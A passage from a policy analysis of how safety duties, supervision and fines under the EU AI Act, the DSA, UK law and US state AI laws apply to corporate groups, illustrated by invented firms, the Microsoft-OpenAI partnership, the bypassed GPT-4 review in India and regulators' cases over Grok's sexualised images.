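The rule's weakness is that computation is a poor measure of danger. A developer can strip the safeguards from a model with a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it. Under the guidelines, the underlying question is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only "indicative". The Commission could therefore try to treat somebody who removed a model's safeguards as its provider, even if the removal took little computation.

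The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes companies that modify a model as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects few companies to reach that threshold at present. For now, the rule therefore leaves nearly all modifiers without a model provider's duties, including some who make a model more dangerous.

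The rule on retraining covers downstream companies that are distinct from the original provider and don't act on its behalf. If Alder Sales retrains the model at the lab's request, the lab remains the provider. Alder Sales looks much more like a separate modifier if it has its own copy of the weights and retrains the model for its own product, even though it and the lab have the same parent. The Commission notes that control over the weights may be an important factor, for instance when a customer fine-tunes a model through the lab's online service.

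### When one authority supervises the whole group

The AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. The original Act made an exception when the same provider developed both the model and the system. A group that put its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another fell outside the exception, because the subsidiaries were different providers.

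The Digital Omnibus closed that gap. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office has exclusive power over most systems "where the model and the system are developed by the same provider". It now has the same power if the two are developed "by providers forming part of the same undertaking as that provider". Recital 31 explains the change in similar terms.

The Act uses the term "undertaking", not "corporate group". The European Parliament and Council added definitions of small and mid-sized companies to the Act but didn't define "undertaking". Its meaning most likely comes from EU competition law, in which an undertaking is an economic unit that can contain several companies. The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, explains in *The concept of an undertaking for the purpose of imposing fines* that a company belongs to a wider undertaking if it can't act autonomously because another company,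 such as its parent, has "decisive influence" over it.

On that test, Alder Sales almost certainly belongs to the same undertaking as Alder Holdings, which owns all of it. Alder Labs very probably does too, since Alder Holdings controls it. Birch Cloud's 26% stake wouldn't normally be enough to make it part of that undertaking. If Alder Sales builds a chatbot on the lab's model, the AI Office supervises it, whereas a national authority usually supervises one that Birch builds.

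Elsewhere, the legislators did use a numerical test. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies follow simpler quality-management rules for high-risk systems, but only if they have no "partner" or "linked" enterprises. Under the EU's standard definition, two companies are generally partners if one holds at least 25% of the other, and linked if one holds a majority of the other's votes. Birch's 26% stake would therefore disqualify Alder Labs from the simpler rules, even though it probably doesn't make Birch and the lab part of the same undertaking.

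National authorities keep some systems even when one undertaking makes both the model and the system. The exceptions are:

- AI systems related to products under the EU safety laws that the Act lists, such as medical devices and toys
- high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply
- certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions
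- high-risk systems for the administration of justice

The AI Office also supervises any AI system that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, such as X, whoever made the model. In both cases, a company that uses the system falls under the Office's exclusive power only if it is also the system's provider or belongs to the provider's undertaking. A hospital or employer that uses Alder's chatbot still answers to its national authority.

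A takeover can therefore change who supervises a product. Suppose an independent company sells software that ranks job applicants and runs on Alder's model. A national authority supervises the software. If Alder Holdings buys the whole company, supervision moves to the AI Office, even if the software stays the same. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company will also have to report serious incidents to the AI Office. If Alder later sells the company, supervision returns to the national authority.

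The advantage is that a single regulator can ask Alder Labs how it trained the model and the software company how it built the product. If a fault in the training caused the hospital's wrong doses, a regulator that could examine only the product might never find it. But Article 75 determines only who supervises. Each company remains the provider of what it developed, and Alder Holdings doesn't become a provider just because it heads the group.

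### How a parent came to pay for its subsidiary's cartel

The meaning of "undertaking" matters even more when the EU imposes fines. In competition law, the concept allows the Commission to fine a parent company for what its subsidiary did, and it means the maximum fine is based on the turnover of the whole economic unit.

The leading case is *Akzo Nobel* (2009). Subsidiaries of the Dutch chemicals group had joined a cartel in choline chloride, an animal-feed additive, and the Commission fined the parent along with them. The Court of Justice upheld the decision. If a parent owns all or nearly all of a subsidiary, the Commission may presume that the parent directs its conduct. The parent can rebut the presumption by proving that the subsidiary decided its own conduct on the market, but parents rarely succeed.

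Alder Holdings would face that presumption for Alder Sales. Others own 40% of Alder Labs, so the Commission would have to prove from the facts that Alder Holdings had decisive influence over it. The Commission can prove decisive influence even when no owner has a majority. In 2013 the Court accepted that Dow and DuPont, which each owned half of a rubber maker, could both be held liable for its part in a cartel. Cedar and Dogwood therefore couldn't rely on their equal shares to avoid liability.

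The rule in *Akzo Nobel* is much harsher for parents than the one in *Bestfoods*, because the parent of a wholly owned subsidiary has to prove that it did not exercise decisive influence over the subsidiary's conduct. In *Bestfoods*, the US government had to prove its case against the parent.

Data-protection law has adopted part of the doctrine. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets maximum fines as a percentage of an undertaking's turnover, and its recital 150 refers to the competition-law meaning of "undertaking". In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about a German property company, the Court held that the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking.

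The Court of Justice confirmed this in *ILVA* (2025). ILVA, a Danish furniture chain in the Lars Larsen Group, had kept the data of about 350,000 former customers for too long. The prosecutor asked for a fine of 1.5 million kroner based on the group's turnover, but the lower court used only ILVA's turnover and imposed 100,000 kroner, according to Slaughter and May's *Calculating GDPR fines for corporate groups*. The Court of Justice ruled that the maximum fine is based on the group's turnover, according to Pingen's *ECJ* (2025). This holds even if the parent wasn't responsible for the breach, according to Ropes & Gray's *What the European Court of Justice's Ruling on Parental Liability for GDPR*.

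The judgment also affects fines below the maximum. McCann FitzGerald's *Quite the "undertaking"* explains that a court must consider the undertaking when it assesses what the fined company can really afford. But *ILVA* was about the size of a fine on the subsidiary. It didn't make the parent pay, which the Commission can also do in a cartel case.

### Whether the doctrine covers model providers

The AI Act's two main provisions on fines are worded differently. Article 99 covers AI systems. For prohibited practices, it sets a maximum of €35 million or, "if the offender is an undertaking", 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. Lower maximums apply to other breaches. Article 101 covers providers of general-purpose models and doesn't mention undertakings. It sets a maximum of €15 million or 3% of "their annual total worldwide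 turnover", whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

The best argument for counting the group's turnover anyway is that Article 101 requires fines to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. A fine based on a small subsidiary's turnover won't deter a huge parent. If only the provider's own turnover counts, a group can also lower its maximum fine by making a small subsidiary the provider, which the Act's definition of a provider makes fairly easy.

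The wording of Article 101 weighs against reading "provider" as the whole undertaking. *ILVA* relied on the word "undertaking" in the GDPR and on a recital that tied the word to competition law, and Article 101 has neither. The Omnibus has made this reading even harder to defend, because Article 75 now refers to several providers "forming part of the same undertaking", which means the Act treats a provider as only one part of an undertaking. The legislators could have amended Article 101 at the same time but didn't.

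However, the same change to Article 75 helps the Commission under Article 99. If an undertaking can contain several providers, the "undertaking" whose turnover counts under Article 99 is probably the group as well, although the Act doesn't define the word there either.

Weller, Habrich and colleagues (2023) argue in *Liability of the Economic Unit* that the Commission couldn't rely on a general principle of EU law instead. In their view, EU law normally places both the duty and the liability on the individual legal entity, and competition law is a special case. They point out that even the EU's rules on illegal state aid, which sit beside the cartel rules in the treaty, generally require repayment only from the company that received the money. Their article was published before *ILVA* and grew out of a legal opinion for a corporation with an economic interest in the answer, so it should be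 read with some caution. But the state-aid example is a good one, and *ILVA* didn't hold that parent companies are liable in general.

The procedural rules don't help the Commission much. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) defines the "addressee" of a case as the provider to which the Commission sends its preliminary findings. It gives the Commission five years to fine "a specific provider" for that provider's conduct. It has no procedure for adding a parent to the case and no rule on group turnover. The Commission couldn't have extended Article 101 through an implementing regulation, but it could have used this one to signal a wider reading.

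The regulation does take groups into account when the Commission appoints outside experts to evaluate a model. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with any provider. This would probably cover the audit firm that Alder Holdings partly owns, which the Illinois rule on auditors might not cover.

The maximum fine under Article 101 most likely depends on the provider's own turnover. The Court of Justice may decide otherwise, since it has often interpreted EU law in ways that make fines effective. Holding the parent itself liable, as in *Akzo Nobel*, would go much further.

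### A €200 million subsidiary in a €100 billion group

Suppose a group with €100 billion in worldwide turnover wholly owns a subsidiary with €200 million. The subsidiary is the provider of a general-purpose model and of a chatbot built on it. The percentages below for lesser breaches come from *EU AI Act penalties enforcement*.

| Breach | Maximum rule | On the subsidiary's turnover | On the group's turnover |
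|---|---|---:|---:|
| Prohibited practice (Article 99) | €35 million or 7% | €35 million | €7 billion |
| Most other duties for AI systems (Article 99) | €15 million or 3% | €15 million | €3 billion |
| Incorrect information about a system (Article 99) | €7.5 million or 1% | €7.5 million | €1 billion |
| Breach by a model provider (Article 101) | €15 million or 3% | €15 million | €3 billion |

Three percent of the subsidiary's turnover is €6 million, so its maximum fine is the fixed sum of €15 million. Three percent of the group's turnover is €3 billion, which is 200 times the fixed sum. The fixed sum is the maximum for any model provider with turnover below €500 million.

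If the most likely readings are right, the group column applies to the first three rows and the subsidiary column to the last. The maximum fine for giving the AI Office false information would then be €1 billion if the information concerned the subsidiary's chatbot, but only €15 million if it concerned the model inside the chatbot, even though the model may pose the greater risk. The EU is unlikely to have intended this difference, and could remove it by adding the word "undertaking" to Article 101, with a reference to its meaning in competition law.

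A fine of €15 million is 7.5% of the subsidiary's annual turnover but 0.015% of the group's, so it would have little effect on the parent. A fine of €3 billion would be large enough to matter to the parent, but it is 15 times the subsidiary's annual turnover, so the Commission would probably collect little of it unless the parent were also liable.

The Commission can apply more practical pressure by requiring a provider to reduce a model's risks or recall it from the market. In an urgent case, the Commission can act before formally opening proceedings and stop the provider from making the model available. A group that wants to keep selling the model in the EU would therefore have a strong reason to pay for its subsidiary's compliance, whether or not the law makes the parent pay the fine.

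## Microsoft and OpenAI: influence without consolidation

Birch Cloud is an invented company, but Microsoft has a very similar relationship with OpenAI. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI, runs OpenAI's models in its data centres, sells them to cloud customers and builds them into Copilot, the assistant in Bing, Windows and Microsoft 365. Many people therefore use an OpenAI model without dealing with OpenAI. Yet Microsoft doesn't control OpenAI under most legal and accounting tests.

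### What Microsoft owns and what it may use

Microsoft and OpenAI became partners in 2019 and have rewritten their agreement several times. Microsoft (2025) announced new terms in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit business, and Microsoft (2026) announced further changes in April 2026. OpenAI posted the same terms both times, and titled its April post *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*.

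Several terms depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people can. The API in the table lets other companies' software send requests to OpenAI's models, and Azure is Microsoft's cloud service.

| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake | 32.5%, ignoring recent funding rounds | About 27% | About 25% in June 2026 |
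| Licence to models and products | Exclusive, except for AGI | Exclusive until AGI, and runs through 2032 even if AGI arrives | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Where OpenAI can sell | Azure only | API on Azure, with an exception for US national security customers; other products on any cloud | Any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
| OpenAI's computing power | Microsoft only, then a right of first refusal for Microsoft from January 2025 | No right of first refusal, but OpenAI will buy another $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner" |
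| Revenue sharing | Each pays the other | Continues until a panel of experts confirms AGI | Only OpenAI pays, through 2030 and up to a cap |

The June 2026 stake comes from Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators. The percentages are "as-converted", meaning they show what Microsoft would own if every investor's convertible interest became ordinary shares. They measure Microsoft's economic share, which may differ from its share of the votes.

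Microsoft has little formal say in how OpenAI is run. *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the restructured company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft once had the right to appoint a director of the nonprofit but never used it, and the 2023 agreements removed that right. Microsoft could send a non-voting observer from December 2023 until July 2024. Neither of the later announcements mentions a board seat.

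The licence gives Microsoft much more access to OpenAI's technology than an ordinary reseller has. Under the October 2025 terms, it covers the weights of OpenAI's models and the code for fine-tuning them. Microsoft also has rights to OpenAI's confidential research, including models meant only for internal use, until the panel confirms AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first.

In February 2026 Amazon committed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud, according to Quartz (2026). In a joint statement with OpenAI that month, Microsoft (2026) stressed that it kept its exclusive licence, but it gave up the exclusivity two months later.

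### Why the CMA found influence but not control

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) is the fullest public examination of who controls OpenAI. The British regulator began looking at the partnership in December 2023 because of events at OpenAI the month before.

On November 17, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive and told Microsoft less than an hour before announcing it publicly. Two days later, Microsoft said it had hired Altman to lead a new research lab. Most of OpenAI's staff then threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned, and Microsoft promised a job to anyone who wanted one. By the evening of November 21, Altman was back and most of the board was leaving.

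If an investor could remove a board that way, it would be hard to deny that it controlled the company. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned to OpenAI without Microsoft's help, but called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver". Altman, the other executives and the staff also put pressure on the board. Microsoft gave its views on the new directors only through Altman, and those views weren't decisive.

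Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. This is the lowest level of control in UK merger law, and too much time had passed for the CMA to review how Microsoft acquired it. The CMA could therefore review the partnership only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control, which would have meant deciding OpenAI's policy rather than just affecting it.

During the inquiry, OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control over it. In September 2024 it instead described Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs and gave examples of Microsoft using that hold. The CMA removed most of these examples from the published decision for commercial confidentiality, so outsiders can check its reasoning only in outline.

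The CMA weighed three sources of power:

- **Money and governance.** Microsoft was the largest investor and had used that position to influence OpenAI's commercial policy. But in October 2024 OpenAI raised billions from other investors and obtained a credit line from a group of banks. By January 2025 the nonprofit's board had also grown from four members to ten, most of them independent.
- **Computing power.** Microsoft had been OpenAI's only supplier for years, which let it put significant pressure on OpenAI. From January 2025 OpenAI could get more computing elsewhere, mainly for research and training.
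- **Intellectual property.** In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration didn't go ahead. But OpenAI did make a deal with Apple, which Microsoft seems to have been content with.

On March 5, 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but didn't control it. The CMA therefore had no power to review the partnership, though it said this didn't mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

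Critics suspected political pressure, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove said that big technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator. Critics also noted that the decision came a day after the formal inquiry opened. The timing proves little, because the CMA had already spent 15 months gathering evidence.

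The decision has a more serious weakness as a guide for AI safety. The CMA relied particularly on the new computing terms, which the companies had agreed only weeks earlier. It might have reached the opposite conclusion in the summer of 2024. If safety duties depended on this test, two partners could shift them from one company to the other by amending a contract, and a regulator would need months to work out which company held them.

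The CMA also asked about commercial policy, such as what OpenAI sells and who it works with. It did find that OpenAI decides which models to develop and what research to pursue. But a company could release an untested model to millions of people without having any control over another company's commercial strategy.

Since the decision, OpenAI has become less dependent on Microsoft. It can sell on any cloud, Amazon is another very large backer, and Microsoft's share has shrunk. The CMA would find it harder today to conclude that Microsoft controls OpenAI.

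### A quarter share in the accounts

Microsoft still accounts for OpenAI under the equity method and states that it isn't required to consolidate any variable interest entity it has invested in.

To find its share of OpenAI's profit or loss, Microsoft works out what it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at their book value, and records the change in that amount. It doesn't simply take 25% of the profit or loss, because its rights in a liquidation differ from its ownership share.

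This can produce a gain when an investor's stake shrinks. Suppose an investor with no special rights owns 30% of a lab with a book value of $10 billion. New investors put in $20 billion, which cuts the first investor's stake to 25%:

```
Before:  30% of $10 billion  =  $3.0 billion
After:   25% of $30 billion  =  $7.5 billion
Gain:                           $4.5 billion
```

Similarly, in its 2026 financial year, which ended in June, Microsoft recorded a net gain of $6.5 billion from OpenAI, mainly because of the restructuring, after a $4.8 billion loss the year before. Microsoft's accounts improved in a year when its hold over OpenAI weakened, so they are a poor measure of control.

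Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results, for the quarter to September 2026, exclude the effect of the OpenAI investment from adjusted profit but still include the revenue from OpenAI as a customer. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that this revenue was $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's total for the quarter. If Microsoft consolidated OpenAI, these payments would cancel out in the group's accounts.

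The public knows how much OpenAI pays Microsoft partly because US accounting rules treat OpenAI as a "related party" of Microsoft, which means Microsoft has to disclose their dealings. Microsoft's revenue from them was $24.1 billion in the 2026 financial year. The state AI laws have no similar category between affiliates and unrelated companies, so they treat an investor that has a great deal of influence but isn't an affiliate the same as one with no influence.

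### Whether the two are affiliates

Microsoft and OpenAI are probably not affiliates under the California, New York and Illinois laws. An attorney general could still argue that Microsoft directs OpenAI through contracts, because none of the laws defines control. That argument was strongest when Microsoft was OpenAI's only source of computing power, but it is weak now that the foundation controls OpenAI and Microsoft has lost most of its exclusive rights.

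The answer would hardly affect either company's duties, because OpenAI's own revenue, about $3.5 billion in 2024, already put it well above the $500 million threshold. Microsoft would count as a frontier developer only for models it trained itself. Supplying the computers for OpenAI's training runs shouldn't by itself count as "acting in concert" with OpenAI in New York or Illinois.

OpenAI would at least have to list Microsoft as an owner in its New York ownership statement if it is still privately held when it files.

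In the EU, Microsoft's stake probably doesn't make the two companies one undertaking either. A national authority would therefore normally supervise a Copilot feature for Word that runs on an OpenAI model, while the AI Office would supervise it if it ran on Microsoft's own model.

| Test | Result for Microsoft and OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Majority of votes | No control |
| UK merger law | Material influence since 2019, but no de facto control in March 2025 |
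| US accounting rules | Equity method and related-party disclosure, but no consolidation |
| US state AI laws | Probably not affiliates |
| EU "undertaking" | Probably separate undertakings |

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

For several years Microsoft and OpenAI dealt with safety through their own arrangement, which Microsoft (2023) described to the British government before that year's AI Safety Summit. The two companies had together chosen capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to go through a review before its first release or its use in a product. A joint Deployment Safety Board carried out the reviews, under processes dating from 2021. Microsoft said that the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

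But in 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without their knowledge. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the test bypassed the joint board. OpenAI had reportedly advised against it.

In June 2024 a Microsoft spokesman told The New York Times that the Indian tests hadn't used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft corrected this, saying that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the safety board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand.

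It is less clear who at OpenAI knew about the test. If OpenAI advised against it, some of its staff must have known about the plan. A Windows Central article on Altman's dismissal described a report that Altman had attended an OpenAI board meeting but hadn't told the board about the test. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the report's allegations. If the report is right, the directors with formal power over OpenAI knew less about the test than some of its employees did.

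Microsoft's 2023 statement could still be literally true, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 before its public release in March 2023. But a reader would have assumed that the review came before any member of the public used the model.

The episode shows how weak a safety duty may be when it exists only between two companies. Even if a contract had required the board's approval, only OpenAI could have enforced it, and it would have had to sue its largest investor and only supplier of computing power. Bing's users had no rights under the arrangement, and no regulator was checking whether the companies followed it. The board also had no technical means of stopping Microsoft, which already had the model and ran the search engine.

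The new state laws may not do better. Suppose OpenAI trains a model above the computing threshold in 2027 and gives Microsoft an early copy. Because Microsoft is a third party, OpenAI would normally have to provide a transparency report, but sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deploying it. If Microsoft then puts the model into Bing against OpenAI's advice, OpenAI can say that it hasn't deployed the model and Microsoft can say that it isn't the developer, so there may be no report from either company.

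The EU AI Act handles this better because one of the companies would have the duty, though that might be hard on it. If Microsoft launched such a product in the EU, OpenAI would normally be the model's provider, whatever advice it had given, unless it had clearly excluded the EU, in which case Microsoft would be the provider.

### Who does the safety work now

Each company's published framework covers its own models, so the frameworks seem to leave OpenAI to test its own models, even when Microsoft sells them. On Azure, Microsoft runs the servers, filters harmful content and monitors customers for abuse.

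Neither the October 2025 announcement nor the April 2026 one mentions the joint board, so it is unclear from the public terms whether the board still reviews anything. The October terms give Microsoft rights to models made after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails", but they don't specify who chooses or checks the guardrails.

This leaves a gap if Microsoft changes a model after OpenAI has tested it. Microsoft told investors in 2026 that it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to cut costs and evaluate its products. One example was a change to how Researcher, a Copilot tool, adapts its reasoning to a question's complexity. That may be a change to the product, not the model. But Microsoft's licence also covers the weights and the fine-tuning code, so it could make much deeper changes.

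In the EU, retraining a model would normally make Microsoft the provider of the altered version only above the one-third threshold. Under the state laws, Microsoft would have the duties only if it counted as having trained the new version. Where neither condition is met, someone still has to repeat the safety tests, either because it is sensible or because a contract requires it. The companies should publish which of them repeats the tests.

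### Whether to treat the partners as one unit

The best argument for treating Microsoft and OpenAI as one unit is that they make money from the same models. Microsoft gains from OpenAI's growth as a shareholder and supplier, and through the revenue share. The $10 billion of revenue in the September quarter was up from an average of about $6 billion a quarter in the previous financial year. About 70% of Microsoft's AI business depended on OpenAI, according to *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). If OpenAI delays a launch for more testing, Microsoft loses sales too, so neither partner is a disinterested check on the other.

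Treating Microsoft and OpenAI as a single unit would also make it harder for each company to blame the other. When a fault appears in Copilot, a regulator could require one joint answer and leave the companies to divide the cost. In the Indian case, it wouldn't have mattered which company had ignored the safety board.

But the two companies also compete. OpenAI sells ChatGPT Enterprise to the same businesses that buy Copilot, and Microsoft sells its own MAI models. Microsoft also has a stake in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, on which it gained $3.2 billion in the quarter to June 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*. If investment and a commercial partnership were enough to create one unit, OpenAI and Anthropic could end up in the same one through Microsoft. Amazon, which has backed both labs, would belong to it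 as well. The unit would then contain a large part of the industry and be almost no help to a regulator deciding who should test a particular model.

Joint responsibility could also weaken competition. If Microsoft had to answer for everything OpenAI released, it would reasonably demand a veto over those releases. It could then delay a ChatGPT feature that threatened Copilot and give safety as the reason. The CMA spent 15 months examining Microsoft's power over OpenAI, and a safety law shouldn't increase that power. Even a joint safety board needs limits, because its members see a competitor's unreleased products.

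The case against treating Microsoft and OpenAI as a single unit is stronger, at least while the foundation controls OpenAI and Microsoft has no power to direct its research. Other rules could provide most of the same benefits. A law could forbid any company to offer another developer's frontier model to the public until the developer has confirmed in writing that it has tested that version. Microsoft would have broken such a rule in India through its own conduct, regardless of its stake in OpenAI. The law could also apply the accounting idea of related parties by requiring a developer to disclose which large investors hold its model weights, what they may change and who tests the result.

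## Grok: one owner, several companies

Elon Musk controls both of the companies behind Grok, a chatbot that runs on models of the same name, whereas nobody controls both Microsoft and OpenAI. Musk's lab, xAI, trains the models, and many people use them on his social network, X (formerly Twitter). Even with one person in control, Grok has been a harder case than one would expect for the view that safety duties should follow control, because Musk's companies keep merging and each regulator still had to choose between them.

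### How xAI and X became part of SpaceX

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Musk buys Twitter |
| 2023 | Musk founds xAI, which builds Grok, and X later offers it to users |
| March 28, 2025 | X.AI Holdings Corp. becomes the parent of both xAI and X |
| About April 1, 2025 | Twitter's Irish company becomes X Internet Unlimited Company |
| February 2, 2026 | Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquires X.AI Holdings |
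| May 6, 2026 | Musk announces that xAI will become "SpaceXAI" |
| June 12, 2026 | SpaceX lists on the stock market |
| August 2026 | SpaceX completes its purchase of Cursor, which makes coding tools |

The 2025 deal valued X at $33 billion, which xAI paid entirely in shares, according to Fortune (2026). After the 2026 deal, Nevada's records listed SpaceX as the managing member of X.AI Holdings, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Merges SpaceX and xAI in Deal Valued at $1.25 Trillion*. The chain of control then looked like this, with Musk's share of the votes as SpaceX expected it to be after the listing:

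```
Elon Musk      -- about 82% of votes -->  SpaceX
SpaceX         -->  X.AI Holdings
X.AI Holdings  -->  xAI, the lab that trains Grok
X.AI Holdings  -->  X Holdings  -->  X Corp.  -->  two more companies
               -->  X Internet Unlimited Company, Dublin
```

The Dublin company provides X to users in the EU, and the British regulator treats it as X's provider in the UK too.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both mergers as deals "between entities under common control", meaning that Musk already controlled the companies on both sides. SpaceX therefore restated its earlier accounts to include the results of xAI and X. That helps investors compare one year with the next, but it would mislead anyone who used the accounts to work out which company was responsible for Grok in January 2026, when SpaceX didn't yet own xAI.

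### The sexualised images

From late 2025 into January 2026, X users were asking Grok to undress real people in photos, and Grok's account was posting the results on X. Some of those people were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. This figure is rough, because the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated it from a sample. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post gives an estimate of about 3 million images in all.

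Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. By January 15, X had announced restrictions on editing pictures of people. Ofcom called this a "welcome development" but carried on, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. Other authorities soon opened cases of their own:

| Authority | Law | Company addressed | Latest known position |
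|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | The provider of X | Opened January 26, apparently undecided in December |
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | X Internet Unlimited Company | Open, but narrower since October |
| Information Commissioner's Office (UK) | Data-protection law | X Internet Unlimited Company and X.AI LLC, the lab | Opened February 3, open in April |
| Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | GDPR | X Internet Unlimited Company | Opened in February, open in April |
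| California Attorney General | State laws on sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | xAI | Demanded in January that xAI stop, open in April |

Reuters also listed inquiries in Brazil, Canada and France.

Ofcom has published the most about its progress. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that users could sometimes see pornography on X without proving they were adults. This had little to do with Grok, and the company fixed it. In October Ofcom set aside the duties that specifically protect children from harmful content and concentrated on illegal content, including child abuse images and intimate images of adults shared without their consent. It hadn't yet issued a provisional finding. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

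SpaceX isn't in the table's third column, even though the British and Irish data-protection authorities opened their cases after it had bought xAI. It may still bear much of the cost. Before its listing, SpaceX warned investors that the investigations could shut the company out of some markets. Reuters noted that it was unclear whether a ban would apply to all of SpaceX or only to xAI, which matters greatly because the group also sells satellite internet. In August, SpaceX said it had set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs, which cover privacy and patent disputes as well as the deepfakes (Swift, 2026, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*).

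### Why some regulators chose the platform and others the lab

The Online Safety Act mostly regulates services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that an AI-generated picture posted on X counts as user content, like a picture made by a person. So X had to assess the risk of illegal images spreading and take them down quickly.

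xAI also offers Grok as a separate product, outside X. In February, Ofcom (2026) said that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images there. The act doesn't cover a chatbot at all if it deals with one user at a time, doesn't search several websites or databases, and can't produce pornography. Even when the act covers a chatbot, it doesn't cover everything the chatbot generates. Ofcom was still considering whether xAI had broken a different rule, which requires age checks for pornography.

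Suppose a user asks Grok for the same illegal but non-pornographic image twice, first in a public post on X and then privately in xAI's Grok app. The same model produces both images, and Musk controls both companies. Ofcom can ask whether X did enough about the first image, but it can't ask xAI the equivalent question about the second.

Data-protection law applies more broadly, to any company that decides how to use personal data, and a photo of somebody's face is personal data whether a lab trains on it or a social network displays it. The Information Commissioner's Office could therefore examine both Grok's development and its deployment, and it addressed both companies. California's attorney general wanted xAI to stop producing the images, so the lab was the natural target. The state's new frontier AI law deals mainly with catastrophic risks, so it would have been a poor fit.

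The European Commission had less choice, because in January 2026 it couldn't yet fine the provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act, while the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, had applied to X since 2023. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools themselves took effect in early December 2026.

Because Musk controlled both the lab and the platform, everybody knew who could stop the images. X restricted them within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, whereas two unrelated companies could have spent those days blaming each other. Each regulator still had to find a specific company that ran a platform, processed personal data or produced the images, because its law applied to that activity and not to everything Musk controlled.

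### Four addressees for one fine

The European Commission had come closest to addressing Musk's companies as a group in an earlier case against X, unrelated to the images. Its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) imposed the first fines under the DSA, totaling €120 million: €45 million for misleading users with blue "verified" checkmarks, €35 million for an inadequate archive of advertisements and €40 million for obstructing researchers seeking public data.

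The DSA places these duties on the "provider" of a platform but doesn't define the word. The Commission decided that the provider of X consisted of:

- X Internet Unlimited Company, in Dublin
- X Holdings Corp., which owns the Dublin company through other companies
- X.AI Holdings Corp., which had owned X Holdings since March 2025
- Elon Musk

They owe the fines jointly and severally, so the Commission can collect the whole €120 million from any of them.

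The Commission reasoned that the DSA regulates an activity, whatever the legal structure of the companies that carry it out. A subsidiary that only follows its parent's instructions can't comply by itself, because the parent makes the decisions that matter. "Provider" should therefore mean the whole economic unit that offers the service, including a controlling shareholder.

The Commission used the decisive influence test from EU competition law to decide who belonged to that unit. Each parent company owned 100% of the company below it, so the Commission could presume influence, as in *Akzo Nobel*. For Musk, it relied on his shareholding, X Holdings' articles of association (the published text omits the details of both) and the 2022 takeover. It also cited his posts from November 2022, announcing the paid checkmark, and February 2023, defending the end of free access to Twitter's data.

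The posts are good evidence because they concern two of the three matters that led to fines. But they predate August 28, 2023, when the DSA began to apply to X, so for the period of the breach the published reasoning depends mostly on what Musk owned. X told the Commission in May 2025 that the Dublin company would have "exclusive decision-making authority" over X in the EU. The Commission recorded this statement but still included the parents, so a group evidently needs more than such a statement to rebut the presumption.

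In 2024 the Commission initially treated every company Musk controlled as part of X's provider. It called them the "Musk Group", which included SpaceX, the tunnelling firm The Boring Company and the brain-implant developer Neuralink. X objected that these companies worked in unrelated markets. The Commission left them out of its final decision but maintained that it didn't need to show a specific link between a parent's business and its subsidiary's breach.

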